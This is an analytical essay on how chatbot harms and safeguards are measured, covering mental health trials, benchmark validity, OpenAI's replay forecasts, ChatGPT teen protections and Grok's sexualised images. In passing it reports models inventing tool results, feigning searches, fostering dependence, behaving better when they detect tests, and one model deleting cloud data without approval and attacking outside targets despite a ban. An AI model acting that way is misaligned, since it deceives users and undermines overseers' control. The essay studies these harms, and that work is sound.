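Claims of benefit need a comparison group as much as claims of harm do. *Generative AI Purpose-built for Social and Mental Health* (Hull, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) followed 299 adults who used a mental health chatbot from Slingshot AI. Depression scores fell by 0.93 standard deviations in ten weeks, a large drop, but the study had no untreated group to show how much they would have fallen without the chatbot. Everyone had at least moderate symptoms at the start, and people often seek help when they feel worst and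 then improve anyway. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026), a randomised trial at several institutions, provides better evidence. It reported benefits from a purpose-built chatbot, though these may not extend to general assistants.

The size of a benefit also depends on the alternative. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024), people felt less lonely after talking to a chatbot than just before, but loneliness also fell over the week in the control group, perhaps because the daily check-ins felt caring. In UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026), 296 new university students spent two weeks texting another student, chatting with a supportive chatbot or writing a one-sentence journal entry each day. Only those who texted a person became less lonely, and the chatbot did no better than the journal. A chatbot could therefore help someone who has nobody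 to talk to but leave someone else worse off if it replaces a friend.

Even a perfect trial reveals only the net effect. Suppose that among a million distressed people, 1,000 would attempt suicide without a chatbot. With one, 200 of these don't, but 150 others do:

*1,000 − 200 + 150 = 950*

The trial would show 50 fewer attempts. It couldn't reveal the 150 people the chatbot harmed, because the totals would be the same if the chatbot had saved 50 and harmed nobody, or saved 900 and harmed 850. Finding the victims requires other evidence, such as chat logs or separate results by age. If most of the 150 were teenagers, the company could restrict the chatbot for them while keeping it for adults.

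Detecting a difference as small as 1,000 versus 950 per million would take about six million people in each group. Only the largest providers could run such an experiment, and they would need to link it to health records because many attempts never appear in a chat. For more common outcomes, such as depression or exam results, a trial needs only a few thousand people, but it must last long enough and include a group that doesn't use AI.

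Adding up different outcomes also requires a judgement about how much each one matters. In the *Directional AI Advice* experiment, patients with the chatbot were less satisfied with their visits and less inclined to follow medical advice. Following less of that advice harms patients if it was good, but helps them if it recommended unnecessary treatment. The researchers decided not to say whether patients were better or worse off overall.

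## How well tests predict harm in real use

A company that is about to release a model can't wait a year for a cohort study, so it relies on tests. Most tests give the model a set of prompts and count the bad replies. For a bad reply to hurt somebody, the tested situation has to arise in real use, the model has to behave badly in it, the person has to act on what the model did, and the action has to cause damage. The expected number of harms is a product of these steps:

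*expected harms = conversations × share with the situation × failure rate × share of people who act on the failure × share of those who come to harm*

A typical test measures only the failure rate. Suppose that evaluators ask a coding assistant and a health chatbot the same questions about combining medicines. The coding assistant gives dangerous answers to 20% of them and the health chatbot to 2%. Half of the people who get a dangerous answer follow it, and a tenth of those fall ill:

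| In one month | Coding assistant | Health chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 10 million | 10 million |
| Questions about combining medicines | 100 | 20,000 |
| Dangerous answers | 20 | 400 |
| People who follow them | 10 | 200 |
| People who fall ill | 1 | 20 |

The coding assistant fails the test ten times as often as the health chatbot but causes a twentieth of the harm, because hardly anyone asks it about medicines. The test still helps people choose which product to ask. If the health chatbot's 20,000 questions went to the coding assistant instead, 200 people would fall ill.

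### How test conditions change the failure rate

A model's failure rate can differ between a test and real use. The scores for users under 18 in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) come from deliberately difficult cases, as do those from OpenAI's self-harm tests, so they don't show how often failures occur in typical use.

Test scores also depend on the format of the questions. In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026), five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, judged how urgently people with various symptoms needed care. They were right 63.6% of the time when they had to pick one of four letters, even if they would normally have asked a question first. With more natural messages, they were right 70.1% of the time. Product features can lower accuracy, however. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026) reports drops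 of up to 8 percentage points when web search was turned on.

Tests with similar names don't always measure the same thing. *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (2026) compares five well-known harm tests on 13 open models. All five take their categories from companies' usage policies, but they use different prompts, judges and thresholds. Their results were fairly consistent for concrete harms such as fraud, but too inconsistent to compare across tests for privacy, political campaigning, and hate, harassment and violence.

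### What people did with medical advice

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues), a randomised trial led by the University of Oxford, provides the best evidence on how people use a model's answers. The researchers gave 1,298 British adults descriptions of medical problems, such as a sudden, severe headache, and asked them to choose a course of action, from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and to name the conditions they had considered. They assigned participants to get help from GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to use whatever they normally would, such as a search engine. Three doctors had agreed on the right course of action for each of the ten scenarios, and four others had listed the relevant conditions.

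The models did well at naming conditions when they received the full scenario, but most of that success disappeared once people were involved:

| Stage | Cases with at least one relevant condition |
|---|---|
| The model answers alone, with the full scenario | 94.9% |
| The model mentions one while talking to a participant | About 69% |
| The participant names one afterwards | Under 34.5% |

Participants without a model had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition compared with participants who used one. The models alone gave the right course of action in 56.3% of cases. Participants using a model chose the right one in at most 44.2% of cases, which was not significantly different from the result for participants without a model.

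The first loss, from 95% to 69%, arose partly because participants gave only some of the necessary information in their opening message, as happened in 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely. The models were also inconsistent. Two participants described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, but one was correctly told to seek emergency care and the other was told to lie down in a dark room. The second loss arose when participants chose among the models' suggestions. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which only 34% were correct, and participants' choices were hardly more accurate.

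Bean and colleagues also gave the models 236 questions in the style of medical licensing exams, about the same medical conditions. Scores on this standard kind of test were largely unrelated to how well people did with the models. In several cases, a model scored above 80% but its users succeeded less than 20% of the time.

Participants were only imagining their symptoms. A person in real pain might describe it more fully, or might panic and read the answer less carefully. The models are also older, since the researchers collected the data between August and October 2024 and OpenAI has since released several generations, including GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Newer models may well ask better questions, which would reduce the first loss. The second would be harder to remove. Even if a model always mentioned a relevant condition, people would succeed only about 50% of the time if they still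 named one half as often as the model did.

A newer study suggests that trained users also have trouble telling good advice from bad. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians used a model on 16 dermatology cases each. The researchers had included some wrong answers and citations without saying so in the invitation. The model made the physicians more accurate overall, but they relied on it even when it was wrong. *More than Decision Support* (2026) follows patients through real illnesses, using daily questionnaires and transcripts of their chats. Unlike a test with imaginary symptoms, this design can record what people do after the conversation, though it has no random assignment.

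### Simulated users

Many developers replace human participants with a second language model that plays the user. When Bean and colleagues did this, the simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, far more often than people did. Their choices also varied too little. For 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, they chose the right course of action in all ten attempts or in none. Simulated patients and people also named relevant conditions most often in different scenarios.

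Differences between simulated users and real people also appear outside medicine. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 people on customer-service tasks. The simulators were too cooperative and seldom showed realistic frustration or ambiguity, so AI agents succeeded more often with them than with people.

*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026), a study with participants from the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria, found that simulated users made agents look better than they were on moderately difficult tasks but worse on hard ones. A developer therefore can't correct the results by adjusting every score by the same amount. Simulated users were the poorest substitute for speakers of African American Vernacular English and Indian English, so a product tested only with simulated users could fail those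 groups without its developer noticing.

### Tests built from past conversations

Another kind of test starts from what real users have already written. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe how OpenAI does this:

1. They take a random sample of recent ChatGPT conversations and remove identifying details.
2. They cut each conversation off after one of the user's messages.
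3. The new model writes the next reply.
4. An automated grader labels the reply for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, and the share of flagged replies becomes the forecast.
5. After release, the same grader labels the new model's real replies, and the team compares the two rates.

Because the sample is random, the test includes common situations about as often as they occur. The main forecast was for GPT-5.4, using conversations that users had held with GPT-5.2. These are some of the results, per 100,000 replies:

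| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing results from tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Helping with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Unsafe help with self-harm | 5.1 | 5.5 | 3.7 |
| Reinforcing delusional, manic or paranoid beliefs | 3.5 | 3.1 | 5.2 |
| Encouraging harmful emotional dependence | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
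| Using a browser as a calculator while pretending to search | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The first two forecasts were excellent, but the last two got the direction of change wrong. A company relying on them would have expected emotional dependence to become slightly less common when it was about to become 2.5 times as common. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5 across several releases, so a true rate of 10 per 100,000 would typically be forecast as about 7 or 15.

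A much simpler forecast, which assumed that GPT-5.4 would misbehave as often as GPT-5.2, did about as well overall. It was less accurate than the new method in 11 of the 20 categories and more accurate in nine, and the new method had no advantage in average score. Williams and colleagues stress that their method was more accurate in eight of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5. But the assumption of no change is bound to do badly in those categories, and nobody knows before release which ones they will be.

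The new method compares more favourably with OpenAI's older tests, which use hard prompts. Over three releases, it correctly predicted the direction of 12 of 13 large changes, while the older tests predicted seven. With small changes included, it got 20 of 27 right and the older tests got 16. The team revised the method after GPT-5.4's release but before looking at the outcomes, so the forecasts were blind but not made entirely before release.

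Replaying conversations also makes it harder for a model to recognise that it is being tested and behave better than usual as a result. When the researchers asked GPT-5.2 to classify transcripts, it labelled at least 98.9% of those from traditional tests as tests, compared with 5.1% of replayed conversations and 5.4% of real ones.

OpenAI did not apply the method to temporary chats, conversations with attached files, or users who don't allow their data to be used for improving models. People may well choose those settings for their most sensitive conversations. OpenAI says the method can't be expected to measure behaviour rarer than one in 200,000 messages. The same grader also produces both the forecast and the later rate, so its mistakes can affect both equally and the two will still match.

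Outsiders can try the method on WildChat, a public collection of a million ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, found that forecasts based on WildChat were wrong by a factor of roughly three on average. These forecasts were far worse for misbehaviour connected with agents' work, which is rare in those short, old conversations.

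### What a fixed conversation leaves out

When a new model is tested on a replayed conversation, the user never sees its reply. Suppose a user wrote that their neighbours were spying on them, and the old model gently questioned it. The new model might agree instead. A grader can flag that reply, but the test can't show whether the user would have developed the belief further or told their family about it. The old model also shaped the earlier part of the conversation, so the test shows how the new model continues conversations that another model has kept from going wrong.

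Suppose the new model endorses a delusion in 1% of replies when its previous reply was sound, but in 90% when it has just endorsed one. If the old model almost never endorsed delusions, the replay will measure about 1%. In long conversations with the new model, the share *s* of bad replies settles where:

*s = 0.01 × (1 − s) + 0.90 × s, so s = 0.01 / 0.11 ≈ 9%*

The test would be accurate about the next reply and wrong by a factor of nine about long conversations.

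Williams and colleagues attribute their largest errors mainly to differences between the test setup and the live product. Leaving out later turns may also have contributed to the failed forecast for emotional dependence, since dependence develops over many messages. In preliminary experiments, they simulated several turns and saw no meaningful improvement. That is weak evidence that later turns don't matter, because simulating them requires a stand-in for the user, and stand-ins have the faults described above.

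### The case for testing with people, and its price

Supporters of interactive evaluation want tests that run over many turns, and sometimes many days, with people who differ in age, language, expertise and state of mind. They argue that some harms can't be found in any single reply. A chatbot can be pleasant in every message and still leave someone dependent on it, which researchers could detect only by measuring the effect on that person. Tests that use a fixed list of prompts also miss differences between users, since a reply that a doctor would dismiss may frighten a teenager.

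In *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems* (2025), Weidinger, Raji and colleagues cite a finding that, as of December 2023, fewer than 6% of generative AI evaluations took human interaction into account. They compare AI with medicine, where staged trials precede approval and doctors report side effects afterwards. In their view, developers should routinely check early tests against what happens after release and revise them. For example, if monitoring showed that AI-written code worked but users often misunderstood it, developers should start testing whether people can read the code.

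Tests with human participants may be slow and hard to repeat, but their expense is easy to overstate. The Oxford-led trial paid its participants £2.25 each, or about £2,900 in total, not counting the work of the researchers and doctors. By comparison, Weidinger and colleagues report that running one large set of automated tests on 30 models in 2022 cost $38,000 in fees for the commercial models alone.

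The time a trial takes is a more serious problem. Collecting the Oxford data took nearly eight weeks, and the results appeared in a journal 16 months later, in February 2026. OpenAI replaced GPT-5.1 with GPT-5.2 after about a month, so a trial of that length would still have been collecting data when the new model came out. A developer can rerun an automated test overnight after every change, but a trial needs new participants each time, and their answers will vary.

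Trials with people are also too small to detect rare failures. Each group in the Oxford-led trial supplied 600 responses, enough to measure a success rate to within about 4 percentage points. If GPT-5.4 encouraged emotional dependence at its observed rate, 600 replies would contain 0.2 cases on average. Trials can identify the behaviours that affect people, and automated tests on large samples can then measure how often a new model shows them, as with Kirk and colleagues' warmth scale.

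### Frequencies, rankings and hazards

A test can estimate how often a model misbehaves only if its cases are a random sample of the use in question, its setup matches the product, the grader's errors are known and the sample is large enough to contain the behaviour. Replayed conversations come closest to meeting these conditions. Judging by their record on GPT-5.4, their forecasts may be off by a factor of two or three, and occasionally by a factor of 20. Estimating the number of injuries also requires data on the last two steps of the chain, which has to come from studies of people.

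Ranking two models is easier than predicting how often each will cause harm, because errors that affect both equally cancel out. OpenAI replayed 54,218 of its employees' coding tasks with GPT-6 Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The monitor flagged serious misbehaviour, such as deleting cloud data without approval, in 34 of Astra's runs and 73 of Sol's. Astra showed awareness of being tested in its reasoning in 9.6% of runs, compared with 2.8% for Sol, which could have made it look safer than it is. The gap remained when OpenAI excluded those tasks, but the ranking could still be distorted if a model was aware of being tested and didn't write it down.

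A ranking also applies only to the kind of use tested. *When No Benchmark Exists* (2026) gives the example of a Norwegian public agency choosing a model with no suitable test in its language. The paper proposes checks that a score responds to the behaviour of interest and not to noise. If a score passes these checks, it is reasonable to use it to compare models. The checks don't establish that the better-scoring model is safe for Norwegian citizens, so the agency has to assess that itself.

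Tests built to provoke failure can reveal a hazard without measuring how often it occurs in real use. For the same system card, AISI put Astra in simulated hacking exercises where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Astra attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention the internet, and in two of 500 when they banned its use. The 12% rate can't be applied to customers' use, because customers rarely set up anything similar and Astra often identified its surroundings as possibly simulated. But the two attacks despite an explicit ban show that an instruction alone doesn't reliably prevent this behavior.

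## Testing whether safeguards reduce harm

ChatGPT can alert parents when a teenager's conversation suggests danger. For this to prevent harm, OpenAI has to build the feature, the alert has to go off in the right conversations, a parent has to act on it, and the teenager has to end up safer. Each stage needs its own evidence:

| Result | Evidence needed | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The safeguard exists | Documentation or inspection | Parents can switch on alerts |
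| It triggers when it should | Test cases with known right answers | A parent gets an alert after a child mentions a suicide plan |
| Behaviour changes | Records of what people or systems do with and without it | Parents talk to their children or call a doctor |
| Harm falls | Injuries or victims, compared with a group that lacks the safeguard | Fewer children hurt themselves |

An alert might reach a parent promptly but lead them to confiscate the phone, after which the child confides in nobody. When the safeguard is a change to the model itself, researchers measure the chatbot's behaviour by grading its replies.

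### OpenAI's scores for sensitive conversations

On October 3, 2025, according to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the company updated ChatGPT's default model to respond better to people in distress. Its automated tests graded the old and new versions of GPT-5 on more than 1,000 difficult conversations per topic. OpenAI also estimated the change in real use and asked clinicians to compare the new version with the older GPT-4o:

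| Topic | Desired responses, old to new | Fall in undesired responses, tests | Fall in real use | Fall by clinicians' ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suicide and self-harm | 77% to 91% | 61% | 65% | 52% |
| Psychosis, mania and similar | 27% to 92% | 89% | 65% | 39% |
| Emotional reliance | 50% to 97% | 94% | 80% | 42% |

All of these figures measure the chatbot's behaviour. They all show improvement, but the amount varies, especially for psychosis and mania. One possible reason is that OpenAI used the same written criteria to train and grade the model, so the model may have learned to meet those criteria better than it learned to satisfy clinicians. The clinicians' comparison also used a different baseline model, so the columns should not match exactly.

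The choice of test conversations could have exaggerated the improvement too. OpenAI picked conversations that were likely to go wrong, so that scores would stay below 100% and leave room to show progress. If a model fails at random in 20% of conversations and a tester collects only the failures, the unchanged model will get about 80% of them right on a second try. If OpenAI selected conversations on which the old GPT-5 had failed, this effect could explain part of the jump from 27% to 92%.

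The clinicians agreed 71% to 77% of the time. If they judged about half of the replies undesirable, chance would produce 50% agreement, and kappa would be between 0.42 and 0.54. That level of agreement is enough to detect a large improvement, but the exact percentages of undesirable replies depend on which clinicians did the rating.

The estimates for real use avoid the problem of selected conversations, but they come from a before-and-after comparison. In the same period, OpenAI expanded access to crisis hotlines and began sending sensitive conversations from other models to safer ones. The 65% fall for suicide and self-harm therefore can't be credited to the new model alone.

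A later update addressed danger that builds up slowly. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes "safety summaries", short notes that carry signs of serious risk from one conversation into later ones. In difficult tests, safe responses about suicide and self-harm improved by 50% within long conversations and by 39% across separate ones. The announcement gives no starting levels, so readers can't tell how much failures fell. A 50% improvement could mean that safe responses rose from 40% to 60%, which would cut failures by a third, or from 60% to 90%, which would cut them by three quarters.

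OpenAI has estimated how many users talk about suicide, but neither announcement reports what happened to those users afterwards. A better reply could plausibly save a life, or make no difference to someone who had already decided to call a friend.

### Tests of ChatGPT's protections for teenagers

The Youth AI Safety Institute, part of the nonprofit Common Sense Media, ran tests on teenage accounts in July and early August 2026, before OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens on August 18. It repeated the same prompts after the launch, for a total of more than 4,000, so the two sets of results can be compared. The institute's funders include makers of some of the products it evaluates, though it says it has full editorial independence.

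Some protections worked. ChatGPT refused explicit sexual role-play, and according to NPR's *ChatGPT for Teens has special safeguards* (2026), it wouldn't give a teenager instructions for losing weight without first knowing their weight. It also encouraged teenagers more often to talk to a trusted adult. Other results got worse. On prompts where clinicians thought a crisis resource was warranted, ChatGPT named a hotline in 33% of replies before the launch and 23% after, according to Fowler's account from inside the institute, *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts* (2026). Referrals to a specific medical or mental health professional fell from 68% to 58%.

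Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts* (2026) puts the number of such prompts at 251. If both hotline percentages are based on those 251 prompts, the 95% interval for the fall is about 2 to 18 percentage points, so the fall is unlikely to be due to chance. It is less certain that the teen mode caused it, because ChatGPT may have changed for all users between July and September. The institute could have checked this by sending the same prompts from adult accounts both times. A similar fall on those accounts would have suggested that a change in the underlying model was the cause.

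OpenAI disputes the result. *Not safe for kids* (Fried, 2026) reports the company's response that, in its much larger dataset, the number of hotline resources displayed to users under 18 rose over the period. But that number could rise even if ChatGPT became less likely to show a hotline in a given crisis, for example because more teenagers used it or OpenAI classified more accounts as belonging to teenagers. To rule this out, the company would have to publish the share of crisis conversations in which a hotline appeared.

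### The missing parental alerts

The parental alerts never went off in tests on more than a dozen new accounts linked to parents, even though testers talked about suicide, self-harm or disordered eating for up to an hour. In one conversation, a tester posing as a 13-year-old wrote that she had cut herself before and wanted to go deeper.

The headline figure of two alerts in 450 prompts is harder to interpret because a prompt is the wrong unit. One alert is enough for a conversation with 30 worrying messages, so even a perfect system would send far fewer alerts than there were prompts. The new accounts are a better denominator. If 13 properly linked accounts produced no alerts, we could conclude with 95% confidence that the system sends alerts for at most about 21% of such conversations.

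OpenAI replied that many of the accounts weren't properly linked yet. It checks that the adult is the parent, which can take several hours, and says it has committed to sending alerts within an hour once the link is active. TechRepublic's *ChatGPT for Teens Adds New Safeguards* describes a November 2025 evaluation by the Family Online Safety Institute that had already found delayed enforcement in OpenAI's earlier parental controls.

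Common Sense Media says several accounts had been linked for longer than the activation period and still produced nothing. Tech Times UK reports that some had been linked for more than three hours. If there were five such accounts, the upper limit would rise from 21% to 45%. That would still be a poor result for a feature parents may rely on in an emergency, but a much less precise one.

Fowler counts four alerts across all the testing, all on accounts with weeks of conversations about sensitive subjects. The institute infers that alerts depend on a history of such conversations. But those accounts had presumably also been linked for longest, so the time since linking could explain the alerts instead. To test which explanation is right, testers could link new accounts, use them only for homework for a week, and then disclose a crisis.

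The test of age detection has a similar timing problem. Over a week, testers sent about 1,000 prompts from adult accounts, mentioning puberty and middle-school homework and eventually stating that they were 13. ChatGPT never switched the accounts to the teen mode. OpenAI says its system deliberately combines several signals and can take up to two weeks, with weaker protections in the meantime. The test therefore shows that an account can stay in the adult version through a week of hints about the user's age, and even after the user states it, but not that the system never recognises teenagers.

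These tests cover whether the protections trigger and what ChatGPT writes. Even if every alert had arrived, the tests could not have shown what parents did next.

### Grok before and after the restrictions

For image generators, a count of outputs can come closer to a count of harms, because a chatbot that publicly posts a sexualised picture of a real woman without her consent harms her by posting it. Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, did this on a very large scale through its public account on the social network X. Users could reply to a woman's photograph and ask Grok to put her in a bikini, and Grok would post the result in the same thread.

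Requests for Grok images rose sharply after Musk shared one of himself in a bikini on December 31, 2025. In *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, a New York Times investigation, Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) found that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images in nine days, compared with 311,762 in the nine days before. Two research groups also took samples: AI Forensics, a European nonprofit, in *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026), and the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), whose counts appear in The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*.

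| Estimate | Images examined | What counted | Share | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Forensics, December 25 to January 1 | 20,000 | People in minimal attire | 53% | Not estimated |
| Conger and colleagues, January 1 to 7 | 525,000 | Sexualised images of women | At least 41% | 1.8 million |
| CCDH, December 29 to January 8 | 20,000 | People in sexual positions, in revealing clothing, or coated in fluid meant to look sexual | 65% | 3.0 million |

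Each group used AI models to label images, and Conger and colleagues also checked a selection by hand. CCDH found 101 sexualised images of children in its sample. It multiplied their share of the sample by the 4.6 million images it believed Grok had made, which gives an estimate of about 23,000. Sampling error alone would put the total between roughly 19,000 and 28,000, and mistakes in judging age from a picture could widen the range.

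The shares differ by up to 24 percentage points for nearly the same period, partly because the definitions differ. None of the definitions required evidence that the person was real or hadn't consented, so the totals overstate the amount of abuse. However, AI Forensics found that 95% of posts mentioning Grok were replies to somebody else's post.

X limited image generation to paying users on January 8 or 9, depending on the source. *Musk's xAI curbs sexually explicit image generation in Grok* (Kapoor, 2026) reported that X announced on January 14 that Grok would no longer edit images of real people into revealing clothing. *AI-generated Image Abuse* (AI Forensics, 2026) found that the share of images with people in minimal attire had fallen from about half to below 10% by January 13 and 14.

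The fall therefore came before the second announcement or at the same time. X may have switched on the block before announcing it, or the payment rule may have driven away the people making such requests. Verified users had produced 22% of the images before the payment rule, so the rule alone would have cut the total by about 78% if verified users had carried on as before, but it wouldn't necessarily have changed the share of images that were sexualised.

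The best later measurement comes from Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou (2026), in *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit*. They used ten accounts to check Grok's public replies at random times and collected two million conversations between February 19 and March 27. Grok had made an image in 51,477 of them. A model that compared the pictures before and after editing flagged 2,643 conversations. About 1,500 remained after human annotation, roughly 3% of the conversations they could analyse.

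This 3% doesn't show a further fall from the 53%, because Fontana and colleagues counted only sexualised images of real people made without consent. They also couldn't retrieve the pictures from 1,436 conversations, some of which users or X may have deleted because they were abusive. If all of those were abusive, the share would be nearly 6%. The study does show that the abuse continued throughout the five weeks, long after X announced that it had blocked it. Nearly a quarter of the targets were private individuals.

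### Mistaking the end of a peak for an effect

Companies tend to introduce safeguards just after a scandal, when the numbers are at their highest. The numbers would usually have fallen soon anyway, because fads pass and because an unusually bad week is partly bad luck. Statisticians call the second effect *regression to the mean*. In this invented example, two image tools suffer the same fad, and one of them adds a filter at the end of week 4 that does nothing at all:

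| Week | Abusive images, tool with the useless filter | Abusive images, tool without it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 50 |
| 2 | 90 | 45 |
| 3 | 110 | 55 |
| 4 | 400 | 200 |
| 5 | 180 | 90 |
| 6 | 110 | 55 |
| 7 | 100 | 50 |

The first company could announce that abusive images fell by 68%, from 400 a week to an average of 130. A longer record would show that the average before the peak was only 100. The error is even clearer from the other tool, whose numbers also fell by 68%.

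Grok's output had risen fourteenfold within days, so some of the later fall probably reflects fading interest. But Conger and colleagues found that after X introduced its restrictions, Grok's public account largely ignored requests to dress women in bikinis, though it still showed them in leotards and one-piece bathing suits. The restrictions therefore very likely reduced the number of abusive images on X, but nobody has measured by how much.

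### Whether the images moved elsewhere

The restrictions didn't cover Grok's own website and app. Nine Reuters reporters tested the chatbot with clothed photographs of themselves and one another, often telling it that the person pictured hadn't consented. The Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images* reports that Grok produced sexualised images in 45 of their 55 attempts in mid-January and 29 of 43 in late January. ChatGPT, Gemini and Llama refused every time. Grok's drop from 82% to 67% may be due to chance, since the 95% interval for the change runs from a fall of 32 points to a rise of 3.

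Desmarais (2026), in *Elon Musk's Grok still being used to generate explicit images*, reports that AI Forensics examined another 2,000 conversations with Grok on January 19 and found that the overwhelming majority of the content showed nudity or sexual activity. People who could no longer make such pictures on X could therefore still make them elsewhere, but this doesn't show that they did, because Grok's website was already producing explicit material before the restrictions. Showing that the abuse moved would require weekly counts of such material on the website from before and after the restrictions.

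Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*, followed posts on 4chan and two unnamed sites over 48 weeks to study two events in spring 2025. On April 28 the US House of Representatives passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which criminalises publishing intimate images, including deepfakes, without consent. A week later MrDeepfakes, one of the largest sites for sexual deepfakes, shut down after losing a service provider.

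They used a *synthetic control*. For each site, they took sections devoted to other kinds of pornography and found the weighted mix that best matched the deepfake section before the events. They then used the same mix to estimate what would have happened in the deepfake section without the events. Suppose the deepfake section normally gets twice as many posts as the mix, and the mix rises from 50 to 60 posts a week. The deepfake section would be expected to get 120, so an actual count of 150 would be 30 more than expected.

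Deepfake activity rose above the estimate on all three sites and stayed there. This is good evidence that passing a law and closing one site did not suppress the activity everywhere. The evidence that users moved from MrDeepfakes is weaker, because the rise on one of the three sites began before either event. Better image generators could also have increased deepfakes without affecting other pornography, and the synthetic control method would have counted that growth as an effect of the law and the closure. The data end in September 2025, so they don't cover any later enforcement.

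Closing a site can also reduce the total number of posts even if other sites gain some. If a site with 1,000 posts a week closes and the others gain 600 as a result, the total falls by 400. Evaluators need to compare the posts lost with those gained elsewhere, and ideally count victims too, since a picture may do less damage on an obscure forum than in a reply that the victim's colleagues can see.

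Comparisons between tools are less informative. CIR's *Grok'd* argues that even basic safeguards can be effective because ChatGPT and Google's Nano Banana have been far less visibly abused at scale. Part of that difference could arise because Grok posted its pictures in public, while ChatGPT usually shows them only to the person who asked.

### Random assignment and staged release

The most reliable way to test parental alerts would be to switch them on for a random half of the families who ask for them. News events, school terms and model updates would then affect both groups, so they would be unlikely to explain a difference in outcomes. Researchers should measure those outcomes outside ChatGPT, for example with questionnaires or hospital records. If the alerts made teenagers stop confiding in the chatbot, its logs would contain fewer crisis conversations even if nobody was safer.

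Serious outcomes are rare, so trial groups have to be large. If 0.5% of teenagers without alerts and 0.4% of those with alerts needed emergency care for self-harm over six months, a trial would need about 70,000 teenagers in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

When the victim isn't the user, a test would have to give the safeguard to whole schools or regions at once. Otherwise, a boy whose app blocks him from making a nude image from a classmate's photograph can ask a friend whose app still allows it.

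A company can also introduce a safeguard everywhere but in a random order. In this invented example, alerts reach three groups of regions at different times, and the table gives emergency visits for self-harm per 100,000 teenagers:

| Regions | January to March | April to June | July to September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alerts from April | 40 | 42 | 34 |
| Alerts from July | 40 | 46 | 34 |
| Alerts from October | 40 | 46 | 38 |

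After the alerts began, visits rose from 40 to 42 in the first group and to 46 in the regions that were still waiting. The alerts therefore prevented about 4 visits per 100,000, and the comparison between July and September gives the same result. A before-and-after comparison of the first group alone would have wrongly suggested that the alerts did harm. OpenAI released its teen protections gradually, and it could have learned whether they worked if it had randomised the order of release and recorded outcomes.

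When everyone gets a safeguard on the same day, as with a new law, the best remaining design is usually an *interrupted time series*. Researchers take many measurements before the change, extend their trend, and check whether later measurements depart from it. A long record helps researchers avoid mistaking a peak for normal conditions, and a comparison series that the change doesn't affect, even indirectly, helps them rule out outside causes. For example, Grok's website would have been a poor comparison for X, because people blocked on X could move to the website and make the restriction look more effective than it was.

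### The costs of a safeguard and of withholding it

Tests of a safeguard should include cases where it ought to stay off. A chatbot that answered every sad message with only a hotline number would never miss a referral, but it would be useless to a student writing an essay about suicide or a teenager upset over a break-up, and it might drive away people who need to talk. In the institute's set of 450 prompts, psychiatrists had judged that 251 warranted a crisis resource. How often ChatGPT offered one on the other 199 would give some idea of how often it makes unnecessary referrals.

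OpenAI compared ordinary replies with and without its safety summaries and found that users had no meaningful preference between them. But an average over ordinary conversations could hide serious harm to the few people whom a summary describes wrongly. The summaries scored 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy, and a mistaken note about suicidal intent could later affect how ChatGPT answers that person's harmless questions. False parental alerts can also do harm, particularly if they reveal something to a parent whom the child has reason to fear.

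The main objection to a trial is that it deliberately leaves some people without protection. This objection is strongest when a safeguard has an obvious benefit and few drawbacks. X, for example, could not have justified testing its block on undressing strangers in images by letting a random half of its users continue. The objection is weaker for parental alerts, which might help some teenagers and endanger others, because nobody yet knows which effect is larger.

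Releasing a safeguard in stages avoids most of the problem of withholding protection if the company would have released it gradually anyway, to catch faults or because it can't verify every parent at once. Some users would have to wait regardless, and choosing the order at random doesn't lengthen the wait. If the company could protect everyone immediately, staging delays protection for some users and needs the same justification as any other trial. Researchers can reduce the risk by keeping existing protections on for everyone, testing the new safeguard against the old one, and agreeing in advance to stop as soon as one group is clearly doing worse.

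## What has to be shared for measurements to add up

No single provider or research group can easily establish whether long chatbot conversations raise the risk of harm to teenagers. Suppose that 2% of teenage users have such conversations, and that 0.6% of those teenagers need emergency care for self-harm within six months, compared with 0.4% of the others. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, a study would need about 12,000 teenagers who have long conversations, or about 600,000 teenage users sampled at random. The largest providers have that many but no record of who went to hospital, and hospitals rarely know which patients had long chatbot conversations. A result from one product might also reflect how that product behaves rather than the length of the conversations.

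### What the contributors would need in common

Providers and researchers would have to agree on seven things before they could combine their findings:
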